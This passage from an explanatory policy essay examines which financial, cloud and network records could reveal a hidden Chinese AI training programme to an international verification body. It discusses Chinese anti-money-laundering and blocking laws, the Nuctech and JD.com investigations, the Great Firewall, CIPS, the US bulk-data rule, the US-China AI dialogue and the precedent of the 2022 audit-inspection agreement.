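Researching companies in China was already risky before that change. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without a permit, and released the employees in March 2025. A verification body would want much the same work done in China, such as finding out who owns a company and where its money comes from.

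### Requests to Chinese banks

China's revised Anti-Money Laundering Law took effect in January 2025. Article 50 applies when a foreign regulator asks a bank in China to identify a customer, hand over transaction records or freeze money. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that the bank must not act on the request unless the request is based on reciprocity or an agreement with China. The bank must also report the request promptly to the Chinese financial authorities, which would alert the government if it were behind an undeclared programme.

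A bank may give a foreign regulator general information about its compliance or operations after reporting the request. Zheng and colleagues say the scope of this exception is still unclear. It might let a bank explain how it checks customers who buy AI chips, but probably not name those customers.

Article 50 also binds foreign-owned banks in China. They can share customer information with their head offices without the customer's consent, but only to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. A bank might therefore lawfully send a file on the developer to its head office in London, but it couldn't use the file to check compliance with an AI agreement.

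China's revised anti-money laundering law requires banks to keep customer and transaction data for at least ten years, up from five. Article 6 also requires them to report large and suspicious transactions to the Chinese authorities (LexisNexis, *Anti-Money Laundering Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)*, 2024). If Beijing agreed to cooperate several years after a training run, its officials could probably still trace the payments.

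China claims a similar power over banks abroad. Article 49 requires foreign banks that hold accounts in China for making payments to help Chinese money-laundering investigations, on the basis of reciprocity or an agreement. A bank that refuses may be fined or excluded from Chinese business.

American courts have used this kind of pressure against Chinese banks. In 2019 a federal judge held three of them in contempt for withholding records about a Hong Kong company suspected of moving more than $100 million for North Korea, and fined each bank $50,000 a day. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records from the Chinese government instead. The judge found that such requests had seldom produced bank records, and an appeals court upheld the fines. The threat was credible because the banks needed access to dollars. A verification body controls nothing that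 banks need, so it would have to rely on governments that control such access.

### Nuctech's mailboxes

Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of security scanners, has faced conflicting demands under European and Chinese law for more than two years. In April 2024, European Commission inspectors made surprise visits to its offices in Poland and the Netherlands under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation because they suspected that Chinese subsidies gave it an unfair advantage. They asked for employees' emails from 21 mailboxes (Van Bael & Bellis, 2026) on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing China's Data Security Law and other rules (China Daily, 2026).

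Nuctech asked the EU's courts to suspend the Commission's demands, arguing that the Commission was investigating territory and people outside the EU's jurisdiction (Wolters Kluwer, *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*). Two courts refused. On the evidence so far, they didn't accept that obeying the Commission would necessarily be a crime in China (Simmons & Simmons, *FSR and Nuctech*). At the April 2026 hearing on the main case, Nuctech defended a company's freedom to organise its own computer systems, and the Commission's lawyers replied that businesses active in Europe must follow European rules (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*).

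On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to carry out or help with the European Commission's measures in its investigation of Nuctech. This was the first use of a blocking statute that China had issued the month before. Such statutes forbid people or firms to obey a foreign authority's demands without their own government's permission. The ministry accused the Commission of "wantonly demanding" information located in China, according to *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026). Violators risk fines, trade restrictions and limits on entering or leaving China.

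Mei (2026) adds in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that Chinese citizens and organisations can sue, in a Chinese court, any person or company whose compliance with the EU made them lose money. Under the regulation, a company's only way out is to ask the ministry for an exemption. Mei expects the Commission to ignore the notice, because EU law doesn't excuse a company for following another country's orders.

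The maximum fines give a rough idea of Nuctech's choice. The Commission can fine a company that obstructs a subsidy inspection up to 1% of its total turnover in the previous financial year. The 5 million yuan fine under the Data Security Law is smaller than that for any company with a turnover above about $70 million. But mailboxes contain personal information, for which China's maximum fine is 5% of turnover. A company whose parent and main customers are in China also risks more than fines if it breaks Chinese law.

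China issued a second notice in August, over a European investigation into the retailer JD.com's takeover of Ceconomy, the German owner of MediaMarkt. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reports that the Justice Ministry again barred everyone from helping with the investigation. A Commerce Ministry spokesman said the EU had arbitrarily demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it irrelevant, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

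The Commission reached a decision despite the notice. On 3 November it found that JD.com had received Chinese subsidies that could distort the European market, and approved the takeover with conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). JD.com needed that approval, so it had a reason to offer commitments. A verification body would have more success with companies that want something from abroad, such as chips or permission to invest, than with a laboratory that sells only to its own government.

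Beijing likewise told companies not to comply with US Treasury sanctions on Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China could hardly call a request extraterritorial if it came under an AI agreement that China had signed. But it could still block American or European investigators who used their own countries' laws to collect evidence for the verification body.

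### Behind the filter

China's border filter, often called the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign services, including Facebook, YouTube and X. When a user tries to visit a blocked site, the filter may send back a false address or break the connection. In 2021 Nguyen Phong Hoang and colleagues found about 311,000 domain names that the filter blocked with false addresses. People in China use domestic services instead. WeChat alone has about 1.4 billion monthly accounts, and foreign regulators have no practical way to demand the records it holds in China.

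State-controlled carriers run China's cross-border network links. A foreign network operator receives traffic only after it leaves China. The operator can record how much data arrives and from which Chinese address, but if the developer sends everything through an encrypted tunnel, the operator sees only the two ends of the tunnel. It cannot observe a training run whose traffic stays on Chinese networks.

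The Chinese authorities can see far more than outsiders can. Internal files leaked in September 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall's designers, showed that it had supplied Pakistan, Ethiopia and other countries with equipment that filters traffic and monitors individual users. If China's own filter keeps similar records, officials could check a developer's connections within hours. The filter hides the programme from outsiders, but such records would make it easier for Beijing to confirm or deny that the programme exists.

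About a billion people in China pay online, mostly through Alipay and WeChat Pay. Since 2018 these apps have had to send payments involving bank accounts through NetsUnion, a clearing house that the central bank supervises. Chinese officials can therefore search these payments in one central system, while a foreign bank sees a payment only if its own customer is involved.

Cross-border payments in yuan increasingly go through the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China launched in 2015. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than in 2023. By mid-2025 it had nearly 1,700 participating banks, about 170 of them connected directly. Unlike SWIFT, CIPS settles payments as well as carrying messages, though many banks still use SWIFT to send it instructions.

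CIPS is less of an obstacle to verification than its size suggests. If the developer sent yuan to the shell company through CIPS, the bulk records that SWIFT gives the US Treasury might not include the payment, but the European bank that received it would still have the sender's name. Only domestic payments are hidden from every foreign bank, and they would be hidden even if CIPS didn't exist.

Public records have also become harder to use. Chinese courts put about 19 million judgments online in 2020 and about 5 million in 2023. The judgment in a lawsuit over an unpaid delivery of chips might once have shown who bought them. From 2022, several Chinese databases of company records and academic papers restricted access for foreign users. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that American research had prompted some of these restrictions. The research included work on military AI by Georgetown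 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had studied public purchasing notices. A verification body that published its methods might lose access to its sources in the same way.

Russia closed its networks later and less completely than China. A 2019 law made internet providers install state filtering equipment, and since 2022 Russia has blocked Facebook, Instagram and X. New phones sold there must come with Max, a state-backed messaging app. Russia's central bank runs SPFS, a substitute for SWIFT that had about 160 foreign participants in 2024. Russia also now lets companies hide their owners and accounts to avoid sanctions. But it makes no advanced AI chips and has a much smaller cloud industry than China. A large Russian AI programme would have to buy its hardware abroad, usually through intermediaries, and would leave more records with foreign sellers and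 banks than a Chinese one.

### What outsiders could see

The table sorts the hypothetical programme's records by whether investigators could get them without Beijing's consent, assuming that the countries holding them cooperate.

| Record | Who holds it | Available without Beijing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented, hours used, login addresses | American cloud provider | Yes |
| Shell company's account and director's identity papers | European bank | Yes |
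| Sign-up and device records of the 300 accounts | Large online platform | Yes |
| Payment that funds the shell company | Sender's bank in China and the European bank | Partly: the European bank knows the sender's name, but not where the money came from |
| Connection from the developer's office | Chinese carrier and American cloud provider | Partly: the cloud provider sees the last address, which may belong to an intermediary |
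| The developer's owners and lawsuits | Chinese registers and courts | Partly, through what remains public |
| Payroll and payments to domestic suppliers | Chinese banks and payment apps | No |
| Staff messages | WeChat and Chinese office software | No |
| Chips and electricity use at a domestic site | Data-centre operator and power company | No, though satellites may show the building |

Investigators could identify the shell company and whoever sent it money. They would need Chinese bank records or an informant to connect that sender to the developer. A developer that put a second company between itself and the sender would add another step that outsiders couldn't trace.

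Hong Kong is a partial exception. CSET notes in its translation of China's Cybersecurity Law that the usual legal phrase for "within China" excludes Hong Kong and Macao. The Data Security Law uses the same phrase, so Article 36 shouldn't cover a Hong Kong bank's records. Hong Kong's financial intelligence unit also belongs to the Egmont Group and can answer foreign requests. If the money passed through the city, investigators might be able to trace it one step further. But Hong Kong has had its own law on state secrets since 2024, and its officials would be unlikely to help expose a programme that Beijing wanted to hide.

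### American limits on data for China

The United States also restricts sending data to China. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transactions that give six "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and the rule counts Hong Kong and Macao as part of China. Deliberate violations carry a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

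"Bulk" means more than a set number of people or devices over 12 months.

| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Individuals' financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A targeted query about the shell company would involve a handful of people, so these limits wouldn't apply. A cloud provider's list of corporate customers and their chip-hours probably wouldn't be covered either, because the rule protects data about individuals. The rule would matter if the body wanted a bank's whole customer file or a platform's login records for millions of Americans.

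The rule covers foreigners who live mainly in China, and those who work for the Chinese government or for certain companies connected to China. If the body had its headquarters in Vienna, a Chinese analyst who lived there and worked only for the body wouldn't normally be covered, but an official on loan from a Chinese ministry would be. The body could avoid most of this problem by hiring its own staff and accepting no secondments.

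The rule also concerns commercial dealings, such as selling data or hiring a supplier, and a company that is legally required to hand over records isn't selling them. If the body wanted to buy commercial data, such as phone locations near a suspected site, an American seller would have to make it promise not to pass the data to a country of concern. Scher and colleagues' technical body couldn't make that promise, because their draft obliges it to share everything with Beijing.

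Two exemptions would probably remove these obstacles for an agreement that the United States had joined. One covers the official business of the US government, so a federal agency could pass on records itself. The other covers transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises, and its examples include US agreements with China on customs, tax and evidence in criminal cases. A binding AI agreement with a clear clause on records should also qualify, but a joint statement by two presidents probably wouldn't. Politics is therefore a bigger obstacle than the Justice Department's rule, since Congress would have to accept that Chinese officials might read the files.

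### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials treat control over data as a matter of sovereignty, meaning that the country where data is stored decides who may have it. In its 2020 Global Data Security Initiative, China proposed that governments should get a country's permission before obtaining data stored there from companies, and that police who need foreign data should use judicial assistance or another agreed channel. China's objections in the Nuctech and JD.com cases follow the same principle. The European Commission, by contrast, looks first at who controls the data, and considers a European subsidiary answerable for emails it can open from Warsaw.

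Beijing also fears espionage, with some reason. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the Chinese company Huawei. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how a verification body would prevent such spying.

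The US government has similar fears. Axios describes a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Each government would therefore suspect that the other wanted a laboratory's records for the secrets in them, whatever the agreement said about how the records could be used.

Chinese views of the United States' motives vary. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow. But after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

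### The AI dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The American announcement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which differ little apart from that name.

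In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their own models. Public statements didn't explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Nothing announced so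 far gives either country access to the other's private records, and checking the military agreement would require access to some of each country's most secret systems.

Governments would choose what to report through the incident channel, so it wouldn't reveal a programme that a government was hiding. Either side could still use it to ask questions. For example, American officials could name the company that funded the shell company and ask China to look into it. Chinese officials could search their own banks' records and send back a short answer. This would satisfy Article 36 because no foreign authority would receive the records.

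Investigators would find it hard to tell whether China's answer was complete. Suppose they already know from European bank records of five payments by the company, and ask China for a full list of the company's payments without revealing which ones they know. If China left out 30% of the payments at random, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the five was missing (1 − 0.7⁵). But Chinese officials could guess that foreign banks had recorded the cross-border payments, list all of those and leave out only domestic ones, which the test would not detect.

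### The precedent of the audit papers

China has let foreign inspectors read sensitive company files before. For years it refused to let an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrecy among other reasons. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that could expel those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued. Some 200 companies were at risk, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement to allow inspections.

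Under the agreement, the Americans chose which audits to inspect, saw complete files and could keep the information they needed. Chinese officials took part in interviews with the accountants. More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong for about nine weeks that autumn, and in December the regulator announced that it had received full access. It examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

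An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement for bank and cloud records. Inspectors would choose the accounts and read the files in Hong Kong or at another agreed site, with Chinese officials present, and would take away only their findings. Beijing would keep control of the data, and the inspectors wouldn't have to rely on a summary written by the government under suspicion. For the arrangement to be reciprocal, Chinese inspectors would need the same rights over American companies' files.

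The audit agreement depended on strong pressure, since the companies stood to lose their access to American investors. It was signed 20 months after the law passed. China may have kept its most sensitive files out of reach. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A military AI laboratory has no foreign listing to give up, so the parties would have to agree in advance to open its records to inspection.
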